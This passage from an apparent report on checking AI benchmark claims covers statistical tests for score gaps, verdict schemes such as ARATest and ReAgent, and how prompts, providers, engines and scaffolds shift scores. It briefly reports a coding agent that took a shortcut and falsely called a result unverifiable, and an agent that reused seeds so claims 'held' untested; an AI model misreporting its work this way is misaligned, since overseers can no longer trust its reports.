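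Averaging more replications doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose four testers get 60, 62, 58 and 65. Their average is about 61, from 400 tasks, but the interval for the gap to the developer's 70 still runs from −1 to 19. The four replications are mathematically equivalent to one larger replication, and most of the interval's width now comes from uncertainty in the developer's score.

An AI developer who still has the model and the scaffold can make the original score more precise by running more tasks or rerunning the same ones. Psychologists usually can't do this because, as Lakens notes in *Replication Studies*, nobody can increase the sample size of an original study after the fact. If the developer refuses to do more runs, the tester may be unable to contradict the claim, no matter how much testing they do themselves.

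### Agreement needs more evidence

A Q of 2.2 does not show that the developer and the tester agree. It shows only that the test found no clear difference, as a small enough test nearly always will. To show agreement, the tester has to reverse the burden of proof, by starting from the assumption that the scores differ by more than the tolerance and trying to reject it. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. As Anderson and Maxwell explain, it succeeds when a 90% confidence interval for the gap falls entirely within the tolerance. (The test combines two one-sided tests at 5% each, which is why the interval is 90% and not 95%.)

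On 100 tasks per run, even identical scores of 70 fail this test, because the interval reaches almost 11 points in each direction. About 650 tasks per run are enough only if the two scores come out within a point of each other. If the true rates are identical, that happens about one time in four. For an 80% chance of showing agreement within 5 points, each side needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05²

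or about 1,440 tasks. Halving the tolerance would quadruple that number.

Some researchers check whether their test is large enough. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points on 1,037 questions from the American law-school entrance exam, but not on an official exam of 77 questions, which was too small. People often declare two scores equal without this check. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model, one altered to use less memory, performs as well as the original, and none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

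### Same tasks, repeated runs, related questions

Treating the two runs as independent wastes information if both sides used the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for the model in either set-up and others are too hard in both, so the runs tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference on each task and calculating the standard error from those differences. Suppose the developer's run solved 15 tasks that the tester's run failed, the tester's run solved 5 that the developer's failed, and the other 80 came out the same. The gap is still 10 points, but its interval now runs from 1.5 to 18.5 instead of from −3 to 23. Chance is no longer a good explanation for the gap, but the case is still undecided if the tolerance is 5 points. At this rate of disagreement, detecting a 10-point drop takes about 150 tasks instead of 353.

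Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed to show that two scores agree. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 cases and found that pairing cut this number by a factor of between 2.3 and 14.7, depending on the benchmark. Singh's question counts are too low because the formula uses 0.84 where it should use 1.28, which gives a 60% chance of success instead of the stated 80%, but the ratios are unaffected. In the median case, the two models disagreed on 12% of the questions. At that rate, showing agreement within 5 points takes about 410 tasks with pairing, compared with 1,440 without it.

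But a tester can pair results only if the developer publishes which tasks the model solved, and none of the 16 sources in Singh's audit released such results for the tasks behind its claim. Total scores aren't enough, because two models can have the same total but solve different tasks. In 145 of the 1,707 cases, the compressed model and the original had identical scores, and in 128 of those they got different questions right.

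*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions and noise in a model's answers to a given question. Averaging over many runs reduces only the noise in the answers. If the developer's claim is limited to these 100 tasks, that is the only noise that matters.

Suppose that in each set-up the model has a one-in-three chance of solving each of 15 tasks, and always gets the same result on each of the other 85. The standard error of the gap is then 2.6 points, and the interval around a 10-point gap runs from 4.9 to 15.1. If each side runs the tasks four times and the averages are still 70 and 60, the interval shrinks to between 7.5 and 12.5. The scores now contradict each other, although the same 70 and 60 were inconclusive when each came from a single run on independent tasks. Both sides need repeated runs to find out how much the scores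 vary.

For a claim about programming tasks in general, the choice of tasks matters too, but combining pairing with repeated runs can still greatly reduce the gap needed to tell two models apart. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, this gap is about 11 points for two typical models in an unpaired comparison with one run each. Pairing lowers it to 8 points, and pairing with averaged runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

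Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a true-or-false test, doing so removes the randomness in the answers but triples the part of the variance that averaging cannot remove.

Related questions have the opposite effect, making a test less informative than its size suggests. If the 100 tasks come from 20 software projects, five from each, and the model always solves either all five or none, the test is only as informative about programming in general as one with 20 tasks. The interval for 70 against 50 then widens from between 7 and 33 to between −10 and 50, which includes zero, so the scores no longer contradict each other. Real cases are usually milder. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test,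 RACE-H.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Correcting even a 40% understatement would widen the interval for the difference between 70 and 50 enough to include zero.

### When the claim is that a model can do something

A claim of a single success needs a different calculation. Suppose the developer's model solved task 37 once, and all ten of the tester's attempts failed. If the true success rate is 10%, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the tester's result is not surprising. The tester would need 29 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%. At nine hours each, 29 attempts take almost 11 days of running time.

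The same calculation shows which success rates a run of failures rules out. After n failures and no successes, the highest rate compatible with the data at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. That limit is 26% after ten failures and just under 10% after 29. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 failures. This assumes the attempts are independent. If a missing file makes the task impossible in the tester's environment, every attempt fails for the same reason, and repeating it adds no evidence about the model's success rate.

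So 29 failures contradict a claim that the model solves task 37 at least one time in ten, but not a claim that it solved the task once. Developers who announce such a success should say how many attempts it took. Even if it took only one attempt, ten failures elsewhere are weak evidence of a difference. If all eleven attempts had the same chance of success and exactly one succeeded, there would be a one in eleven chance that it was the developer's.

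A test that is too small to rank two models can still put a useful upper limit on one model's success rate if that model has no successes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this point about safety tests, where a "success" is a harmful answer. HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, has only 18.7% power to detect the difference between a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time and one that gives them 0.5% of the time. But if a model gives no harmful answers to 400 such requests, its rate is probably below 0.75%.

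### Other criteria on the same scores

Researchers have proposed many other ways to decide whether a result has replicated. Several need a baseline, so suppose an older model is known to solve 45% of such tasks and the developer claims the new model is better. The table applies six criteria to the two possible outcomes, treating runs as independent.

| Criterion | Developer 70, tester 60 | Developer 70, tester 50 |
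|---|---|---|
| Q exceeds 3.84 | No clear difference | Different |
| Tester's score falls in the prediction interval, 57 to 83 | Yes | No |
| Both scores are significantly above 45 | Yes | No |
| Small telescopes | Replicated | Inconclusive |
| Equivalence within 5 points | Not shown | Not shown |
| Pooled score is significantly above 45 | Yes, at 65 | Yes, at 60 |

A prediction interval is the range in which a new score should fall if only chance separates it from the original. Lakens points out that checking a new score against this interval is equivalent to the difference test. Both methods assume that the two studies measure exactly the same thing, so they count small real differences between laboratories as failures. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* warns that such measures typically understate success for this reason.

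Requiring significance in both studies is a poor test of replication. Hedges calculates that if two studies measure an identical effect and each has 80% power, they agree on whether it is significant only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two studies with 10% power would agree 82% of the time, mostly because both would miss the effect. The criterion also ignores the size of the effect. Lakens describes a study of whether hostile words make people judge others more harshly, which originally reported an effect of 3.01 standard deviations. A large replication found an effect of 0.06. This was significantly above zero, so the finding replicated by this criterion, but the replicating team considered the effect too small to matter.

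On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn argues that a non-significant replication isn't enough to show failure, because the effect must also be too small for the original study to have detected. His "small telescopes" method takes the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting and tests whether the replication's result is significantly smaller. For the developer's 100 tasks, that effect is a score of about 53, or 8 points above the older model. A tester's score of 50 isn't significantly below 53, so it would be inconclusive, and showing a failure would take a score of 44 or less. *Small telescopes* (2015) presents this as an advantage, because it separates noisy replications from those that show the effect is too small for the original study to have detected.

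The difference test and the small-telescopes method thus give different results for the 50, and neither is wrong. The 50 contradicts a score of 70, but not the weaker claim that the new model beats the old one by a detectable amount. Lakens objects that the 33% is arbitrary, and would rather have researchers name the smallest effect that matters. In one dispute about reaction times, the original researchers said in advance that they would consider an effect of 50 milliseconds or less negligible, and a large replication could then rule out anything bigger. An AI developer could similarly say how many points the new model must score above the old one to be worth using.

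### Pooling instead of a verdict

It may be unnecessary to decide between the 70 and the 60. If both sides followed the same procedure, they have together tested the model on 200 tasks, of which it solved 130. Its estimated success rate is 65%, with an interval from 58 to 72, which is more precise than either score alone. With the four testers from the earlier example, the total is 315 out of 500, or 63%, with an interval from 59 to 67. The five scores vary no more than chance would explain (Q is about 3.9, and the threshold for five studies is 9.5). Most plausibly, the model solves about 63% of such tasks and the developer had a lucky run. Customers should therefore expect about 63%, even if nobody made a mistake.

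A yes-or-no verdict would discard this information and can even reverse the meaning of a result. Anderson and Maxwell cite an example in which the p-value was 0.033 in the original study and 0.198 in the replication. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect, and a result is usually called significant if it is below 0.05.) The replication "failed", but the combined p-value was 0.016, so the evidence for the effect was stronger than before. FORRT, a group that promotes open and reproducible research, describes the choice as a trade-off, because a yes-or-no verdict gives a clear decision but forces a matter of degree into success or failure.

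However, pooling works only if the original result is unbiased. If the developer ran the model five times and published the best score, that score is probably too high, and so is any average that includes it. In the example with 15 uncertain tasks, picking the best of five runs adds about two points. Lakens thinks such selection is a good reason not to judge replications by whether the pooled effect is significant. *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects* adds that a very convincing original will almost certainly make the pooled result significant, even if the replication found little effect. In the last row of the table, for example, the 70 and the 50 pooled together still beat the older model.

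Results can also disagree when their effects point in the same direction. Hedges and Schauer (2019), in *Consistency of Effects Is Important in Replication*, imagine five studies with true effects of 0.1, 0.2, 5, 10 and 20. All are positive, but few scientists would call the smallest and the largest replications of each other. Averaging the 70 and the 50 would hide a disagreement in the same way. If the model scores 70 with the developer's scaffold and 50 with the tester's, a pooled score of 60 describes neither result, and anyone choosing between the scaffolds needs both scores.

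## Verdicts beyond pass and fail

A tester who may only report "pass" or "fail" cannot say that a gap was too uncertain to judge, or that 12 of the 100 runs crashed. Some verdict schemes allow for such results. The most explicit one for research claims is in ARATest, a software library that He, Liu and Chen (2026) describe in *From Prose to Properties*. It works on structured records of papers that link each claim to the tables or experiments behind it.

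### How ARATest reaches a verdict

Before collecting evidence, whoever makes the claim specifies which cases may test it, which quantities to observe in each case, and what relation the claim requires between them, so that nobody can adjust the test to suit the result. For the developer's score of 70, a case could be one full run of the 100 tasks with the named model version and scaffold. The quantity would be the percentage of tasks solved, and the required relation would be that this percentage is within 5 points of 70.

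Whether a contrary result counts against a claim depends on the cases the claim covers. One paper in the collection that He and colleagues studied claims that, on four named datasets, a new measure is better than ordinary accuracy at predicting how well image classifiers will do on unfamiliar pictures. The published correlations support the claim on all four. On a fifth dataset, which the claim excludes, the order reverses, with correlations of 0.582 for the new measure and 0.980 for ordinary accuracy. ARATest reports this as a documented boundary, and the claim still holds. If the paper had claimed an advantage on such datasets in general, the same reversal would have made that an over-claim.

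The verdict also depends on what counts as one case. Another claim was that a statistical method's average detection rate stays between 0.13 and 0.23 when the random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices) changes. One seed gave 0.235, but the average over three seeds was 0.2075, so the claim held. Treating each seed as a separate case would have wrongly refuted the claim, which was only about the average.

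In each case the relation then holds, fails or remains undecided. When a claim compares two printed scores, ARATest leaves the case undecided if the scores differ by less than half a unit in the last printed decimal place. For example, 88.4 against 88.4 is undecided, because rounding may hide a small difference in either direction. This rule accounts only for rounding, not for chance variation between runs, so a claim can "hold" because of a difference that would disappear in a rerun.

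Finally, the cases combine into a verdict. A universal claim requires the relation in every case. A single failure makes it violated, it holds only if every case holds, and otherwise it is inconclusive. A count claim requires the relation in at least k of n cases. If T cases hold and F cases fail, the claim

- holds if T ≥ k,
- is violated if n − F < k, because there would be too few successes even if every undecided case went its way,
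- is inconclusive otherwise.

Suppose a developer compares models A and B on four benchmarks:

| Result on the four benchmarks | "A beats B on all four" | "A beats B on at least three" |
|---|---|---|
| Three hold, one undecided | Inconclusive | Holds |
| Three hold, one fails | Violated | Holds |
| Two hold, one undecided, one fails | Violated | Inconclusive |
| Two hold, two fail | Violated | Violated |
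| Three hold, one missing | No verdict | No verdict |

Every violation comes with a record of the cases it is based on, so anyone can repeat the calculation. A pass supports the claim only for the cases checked.

### Why some tests give no verdict

"Inconclusive" means that the tester has the observations but they don't settle the claim. If a benchmark result is missing, ARATest gives no verdict, because there is no observation to judge and leaving the benchmark out would turn a claim about four benchmarks into a claim about three. This is stricter than logic requires. In the last row of the table, A has already won three benchmarks, so the missing result can't change the answer to "at least three". But the rule stops people from getting a favourable verdict by omitting an awkward case.

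He and colleagues don't always follow this rule in their own reporting. In one series of automated tests, they list five results as inconclusive, but four of those tests had returned no cases and so, by their own definition, should have no verdict.

If a paper's tables don't contain the answer to a question, ARATest can send an AI agent to run the paper's released code. The agent first repeats the experiment with its original settings. If it doesn't get the reported value, it stops and returns no cases. ARATest treats this as a finding about the released code, which may differ from the code the researchers ran. If it does differ, further runs would test a different program.

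For capability claims, however, the dispute is often about the reported value itself. If a developer publishes a scaffold with a score of 70, and testers who follow the stated procedure keep getting 50, calling this a finding about the code would be too lenient. ARATest can handle such disputes, but only if someone declares the comparison with the published value as a separate claim, so that the result of 50 can count as a failure.

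If the original experiment reproduces and the agent then finds a case that fails, ARATest still reports the failure only as feedback, which means a possible violation for a person to examine along with the agent's code and logs. The agent designs the details of the experiment itself, so it may have used the wrong metric, dropped a baseline or skipped a control. Successes need the same scrutiny, because an agent that was supposed to change the random seed but didn't would report that the claim held without having tested it. In the automated tests, something close to this happened in three of the four successful batches on one paper, where the agent reused a seed or data order that was already in the record.

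### What happened to 243 claims

He and colleagues applied ARATest to 243 claims from 33 research records, most of them on machine learning. They could test 54 against the reported evidence. Of these, 32 held, 8 were violated and 14 were inconclusive. Of the other 189, most needed a different method, such as a mathematical proof, or had no clear meaning, and 16 lacked usable evidence. The share of testable claims may be smaller in new papers, because the researchers designed ARATest's claim types using these 243.

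Only four of the eight violations came from the original sources. Two were numerical errors in papers, which their authors confirmed. One paper stated that a method trained 8.4 times as fast as an alternative, but its own table gave training times of 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66. The other two were smaller mismatches, one in a table caption and one in released data. The remaining four violations came from the software that converted the papers into structured records. It had swapped two column headings in one table, turned two cautious claims into strict ones, and recorded an analysis of its own as a claim from the paper. These four were faults in the test materials, and finding them required a check against the original sources. Duhem's problem applies here too, since "violated" only means that the claim and the evidence, as recorded, can't both be right.

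Half of the inconclusive results were due to rounding. One paper reported a gain of 21.8 points, from 57.3 to 79.1. Each score could be off by 0.05, so the true gain could be anywhere from 21.7 to 21.9, but only gains between 21.75 and 21.85 round to 21.8. The unrounded scores would show whether the reported gain is correct.

Fixed rules have the advantage of giving the same verdict every time. He and colleagues planted 553 errors in tables, and ARATest found all of them. A language model that judged the same evidence found 342, and 319 when it could use a calculator. Over five attempts, the model without a calculator gave a consistent verdict on only 396 of 504 sets of evidence. A judge whose verdict varies between attempts can hardly settle a dispute between a developer and a tester. But ARATest's perfect result depends on each claim being translated correctly into its terms, and only AI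 reviewers checked the translations.

### Inconclusive and error in telecommunications

Telecommunications engineers have used such verdicts for decades in conformance testing. A laboratory tests whether a manufacturer's equipment follows a network's protocols before the equipment joins the network. The manufacturer first states which capabilities the equipment has, and the laboratory checks them. The international standard for this testing is ISO/IEC 9646, and the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, has a counterpart that is still in force (ITU, 1995).

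The European Telecommunications Standards Institute's vocabulary *Advanced Testing Methods (ATM)* (1993) defines the verdicts pass, fail and inconclusive. A test passes if the outcome is evidence that the equipment conforms and nothing invalid happened during the test. It fails if the outcome shows that the equipment doesn't conform, or if the equipment did something invalid. If neither verdict is possible, the result is inconclusive.

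The standard has separate terms for problems with the test itself. A "test case error" is a mistake in the test, and "abnormal termination" means the test system stopped the test early. Test case errors can be in the written specification or in the program that carries it out. In AI testing, a specification error would be a wrong answer key for a benchmark task, which affects everyone who uses the benchmark. A program error would be a tester's faulty installation of a sound task, which affects only that tester. Guidance on test reports in *Conformance Testing* (1993) lists a test with such a defect as "not run". An inconclusive test without a defect counts as run, and someone has to analyse it by hand.

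TTCN-3, a programming language for writing conformance tests, adds rules for combining verdicts. In the version that ETSI (2021) published, each part of a test starts with the verdict "none", which can then only get worse. Inconclusive overrides pass, and fail overrides inconclusive. ARATest ranks the outcomes of a universal claim in the same order. TTCN-3 also has a fifth verdict, "error", which only the test system can set and which no other verdict can override, not even fail. This makes sense because a fail recorded by a broken test system may be a symptom of the breakdown.

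Timeouts show why the difference between fail and error matters. A TTCN-3 test can include its own timer and fail the equipment for being too slow, but if the whole test overruns a limit set from outside, the verdict is error. AI testers could make the same distinction. If the agreed procedure allows two million tokens per task and the model runs out, it has failed the task. If the tester's computer shuts down all jobs at midnight while the model is still working, the verdict is error.

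### Blocked or mismatched

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Beyond the Text*, which tests whether papers written by AI agents match the code released with them. Their system, ReAgent, reads the code, runs the experiments and labels each result as Matched, Mismatched, Blocked or Not Reproduced.

One AI-written report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, and ReAgent measured 30.66. ReAgent had managed to run only the final evaluation stage of the experiment. The earlier stage, which generates the images, needed a file containing the trained model, but the file supplied under that name was actually a web page. ReAgent therefore labelled the result Blocked rather than a mismatch. The 30.66 is a real measurement, but it doesn't test the procedure behind the 32.24. Anyone who saw only the two numbers would probably have concluded that the reported score was exaggerated.

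A matching score can also mislead. Shen and colleagues audited 96 code collections and found that 33 reproduced their reported scores, but eight of those had problems in the code, such as a method that differed from the one described. In those eight cases, the matching score is not evidence for the claim as written.

When Shen and colleagues calculate ReAgent's accuracy, they count Mismatched, Blocked and Not Reproduced together as negative, because none of them supports the claim. This grouping is reasonable for judging whether the released materials back up the claim, but someone who wants to know whether the claim is false needs the separate labels in the audit report.

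### Counting unclear results as failures

Some researchers use a single label for everything that falls short. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent recompute 2,190 claims from 20 papers based on SEER, a US cancer registry. A number within 5% of the published one counts as reproduced, and one between 5% and 10% away counts as close. Everything else is "not reproduced", including missing or unclear results and numbers that match but come from an invalid method.

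The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims, came close on 3.5% and did not reproduce 19.2%. It would be easy to read this as meaning that almost a fifth of the claims are doubtful. But Liu and colleagues also investigated the causes of the 420 failures:

| Cause | Claims |
|---|---|
| Data unavailable | 212 |
| Other data problems, such as records revised since publication | 39 |
| Mistakes by the agent | 48 |
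| Analysis not described precisely enough | 47 |
| Software unavailable, so the agent used an approximation | 28 |
| Suspected mistakes in extracting or grading the claim | 20 |
| Unknown | 26 |

None of these categories describes an error in the original paper, although some of the unknown cases could be errors. About half of the failures are claims that the agent couldn't test because it didn't have the data. Without those 212 claims, the share reproduced would be 86%.

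The strict rule still suits a test of how much an AI agent can reproduce, because the agent gains nothing by giving up. It also denies credit for a number that the agent copied from the paper or reached by luck. Liu and colleagues do separate these outcomes elsewhere in the same study, when they test whether findings survive a different analysis. There they use "inconclusive" for evidence that can't support a verdict, "unavailable" for missing inputs and "not tested" for comparisons that they ruled out beforehand.

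### The schemes compared

The table shows roughly how each scheme's verdicts correspond to contradiction, non-reproduction and undefined outcome.

| Scheme | Contradiction | Non-reproduction | Undefined outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARATest (He and colleagues) | Violated | Inconclusive; feedback, until someone has checked the run | No verdict |
| ReAgent (Shen and colleagues) | Mismatched, if the gap exceeds chance | Mismatched, if chance could explain the gap; Not Reproduced | Blocked |
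| ISO/IEC 9646 and TTCN-3 | Fail | Inconclusive | Test case error; abnormal termination; error; none; sometimes inconclusive |
| SEER study (Liu and colleagues) | Not reproduced | Close; not reproduced | Not reproduced |

ReAgent's row is partly a guess because the main text of *Beyond the Text* doesn't define Not Reproduced or specify how big a gap counts as a mismatch. In telecommunications, "inconclusive" covers both a test that finished without settling anything and one that stopped partway, so the log has to show which happened. For example, a sample program in the TTCN-3 standard sets the verdict to inconclusive when part of the test is shut down before it finishes.

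The same word can also mean different things in different schemes. "Not reproduced" in the SEER study may mean that nobody had the data, while a non-reproduction in this report requires a valid attempt. Anyone who moves a verdict from one scheme into another's table of results therefore needs to check the reason behind it first.

### The cost of a third verdict

A third verdict, "inconclusive", can protect weak claims. He and colleagues ran six tests with fresh experiments, and none ended in a violation. In one, a paper's stated setting differed from the one in its released code. Switching to the stated setting lowered the method's detection rate by about 0.042, with a 95% interval from 0.030 to 0.053. The difference is clearly real, but the rule they had set in advance allowed anything below 0.05, so the verdict was inconclusive. They acknowledge that this verdict reflects how strict they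 chose to be. Among the 14 inconclusive claims from the main study, two contained small overstatements.

The person making the claim can also aim for an inconclusive result. Authors could write a claim's formal version to leave out the hard cases, as He and colleagues warn. A vague claim works just as well, because a tester can't show that a result violates a relation nobody has stated. Testers can misuse the third verdict too. In *Beyond the Text*, a general-purpose coding agent took a shortcut to save computing time and wrongly reported that an improvement was unverifiable. ReAgent ran the full procedure and got exactly the reported score.

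Withholding materials is the simplest way to avoid a bad verdict. Before their audit, Shen and colleagues set aside 92 of 188 code collections as unverifiable, 79 of them because a dataset or model file was unavailable. There is no sign that anyone withheld files on purpose. But a developer who expects the tester to get 50 instead of 70 is better off with Blocked than with Mismatched, and can get that verdict by leaving out one file. Under the SEER study's rule, the missing file would count against the developer.

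Going back to two verdicts would be an overreaction, because a tester can keep Blocked as a separate label and still ask who caused the obstacle. Suppose a reader gives the developer's claim a probability of 0.8. If the tester's own connection failed, the probability should stay at 0.8, because the failure is unrelated to whether the claim is true. But suppose developers with true claims leave out a necessary file 10% of the time, and developers with false claims 30% of the time. A missing file then lowers the odds that the claim is true from 4:1 to about 1.33:1, and the probability to about 0.57. These percentages are invented, but a missing file is evidence against the claim whenever developers with false claims leave files out more often. If the developer supplies the file when asked, the tester can then run the test.

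## Experiments that change the test and keep the model

A tester who has every file must still choose a prompt, a scaffold, a company to serve the model, and limits on time and memory. These choices may differ from the developer's. Several research groups have measured how much these choices matter by testing one model repeatedly and changing one part of the procedure at a time.

### Prompts, temperature and seeds

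Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, examined GPQA Diamond, one of the simplest tests in use. The test has 198 science questions with four possible answers each, so an evaluator has little to decide beyond the prompt and the sampling settings. Four public programs for running it use four different prompts, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores also varied within this range when the set-up stayed the same.

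The required answer format can matter more than the wording. In its regular benchmarking, Epoch AI gives no points for an answer that doesn't follow the format in the prompt. Under this rule, the older model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine small models on three mathematics tests. Two of these are competition papers, AIME'24 with 30 problems and AMC'23 with 40, so a single problem is worth about 3 points. When they ran each model 20 times and changed only the random seed, scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 on AMC'23. Even after averaging over seeds, changing the temperature shifted scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which restricts the model to its most likely tokens, shifted them by up to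 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores.

The effect of temperature also depends on the model. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points at temperature zero, but Bjarnason and colleagues found almost no change for Devstral-2, another coding model. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% at its recommended temperature and 63.8% at zero.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computing clusters. On AIME'24, scores averaged over several seeds differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Much of this may be chance, because these models' scores have a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs. With five averages of ten runs each, the highest and lowest would typically differ by 4 or 5 points even on identical machines.

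### Published gains that shrank

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models in one standard set-up, with ten seeds on the small tests. Many were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The developers of one family, Open-RS, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. In the retest, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 on AIME'24, and the model they started from scored 28.7.

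Based on the spread between runs, the 95% interval for the largest of these gains is about −3 to 8 points. The retest therefore contradicts a 10-point gain on these 30 problems in the standard set-up, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the original scores under the developers' own settings.

Some gains remained under the standard set-up. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, scored 37.0 on AIME'24 and also did better on other tests. Models trained on worked solutions from larger models generally kept their gains too. Some other gains held on AIME'24 but mostly disappeared on AIME'25, which suggests that the training had fitted the older test too closely.

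### Companies that serve the model

Testers often use an open model through a provider, a company that hosts the model and sells access to it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, four times each, and found differences for every model. It traced them to several faults:

- Some providers refused requests because too many had arrived in a short time. Testers call this a rate limit.
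- Some returned empty or incomplete answers, although the model had not reached its token limit.
- Some cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised.
- Some did not allow enough tokens for the test. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 to be tested properly, and Epoch AI excluded providers with lower limits.
- One provider, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the setting for reasoning effort from the intermediary OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

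A few answers also ran past a ten-minute time limit or repeated themselves endlessly. Providers served the new model GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Outside testers usually want to check a developer's claim soon after release, when these faults are most common.

Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as a wrong answer if it still failed. That rule suits a comparison of providers, because refused requests affect customers too. For its ordinary published scores, Epoch AI ensures that no errors remain, except in what it calls pathological cases. Because the experiment counted undefined outcomes as failures, its score gaps exaggerate how much worse the model's actual answers were. For example, if a provider refused 14 of 100 requests at random, a model that would have scored 70 would score about 60.

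*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 51.55% of 1,319 school mathematics problems with a limit of 256 tokens, 91.96% with 512 and 93.25% with 1,024. Raising the limit to 4,096 made almost no difference. A slightly low limit may therefore lower the score by a point or two, but one that cuts off most answers can invalidate the test.

Newer comparisons still find differences between providers. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered the larger gpt-oss model and found that scores differed by up to 9.5 points on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 4.8 points on a combination of tests. The software that connects the tester to the model can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax of a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between MiniMax's own interface and the standard one. Many testers use the standard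 interface because it works with almost every model.

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, investigated after users reported odd scores. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these users had chosen the wrong sampling settings, but the investigation also found widespread differences between the official service and other providers. Moonshot has an interest in blaming others for low scores, but it has released most of its tests, with its own reference scores on several of them, so testers can check a provider before using it to judge the model.

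### The same model on different software

A tester can avoid providers by downloading an open model, but then has to choose an inference engine, the program that runs the model's calculations. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five engines with a reference program on five models and four benchmarks. They kept the prompts, precision and graphics processor the same, set the temperature to zero and averaged the results over twelve seeds.

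The biggest gap was on the school mathematics problems, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with the engine Ollama. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst engine was about 3 points, and in seven combinations it was 1 point or less. Pape and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to default settings, which a tester can correct, and partly to small numerical differences.

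These numerical differences arise because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A model chooses each token by comparing probabilities, and a tiny change can reverse the order of two that are nearly equal. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the word "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run and trailed it by 46.64% to 46.65% in another. The rest of the answer then follows from a different word, and a long chain of reasoning may end at a different result.

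Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of questions processed together). With a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of one reasoning model's scores was 9.15 points on AIME'24 and 1.04 points on a larger test of 500 mathematics problems. The variation on AIME'24 disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which take twice the memory and time.

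Averaging many runs also makes scores more stable. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 64 runs at a temperature of 0.7, the standard deviation between set-ups fell below 1 point for all four models, even with 16-bit numbers.

### Scaffolds

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changes the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Bjarnason and colleagues found a larger gap with Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5% over ten runs in one scaffold and 34.9% over ten runs in another. But one scaffold allowed 500 tool calls per task and the other only 100, which may explain part of the gap.

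Comparisons of public leaderboard entries have a similar problem. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that on the SWE-bench leaderboard, scores for the same model in different scaffolds had a median range of 15.6 points. Repeat entries with the same model and scaffold had a median range of 5.4 points. Different teams submitted these entries at different times, without holding other conditions constant.

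In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven recent models in three widely used coding scaffolds and, for comparison, reran models in the same scaffold with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as a rerun. Switching models changed 26%. *WatchPoint* (2026) found a similar rate for reruns, with 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks changing outcome between two supposedly identical runs at temperature zero. Overall scores change less than this because tasks that go from fail to pass partly offset those that go from pass to fail.

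On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could bound eight of twelve differences between scaffolds within 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model they tested, scored 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% and 93.4% in the other two scaffolds. But the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the others with Qwen3.8-27B, and 14 points above one of them on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A tester therefore can't correct for a scaffold by adding a fixed number of points.

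Liu and Han also show that a single run can mislead. When they first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, its best and worst scaffolds scored 0.2 points apart. In a rerun, one scaffold scored 3.4 points below another, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, no difference between scaffolds was significant.

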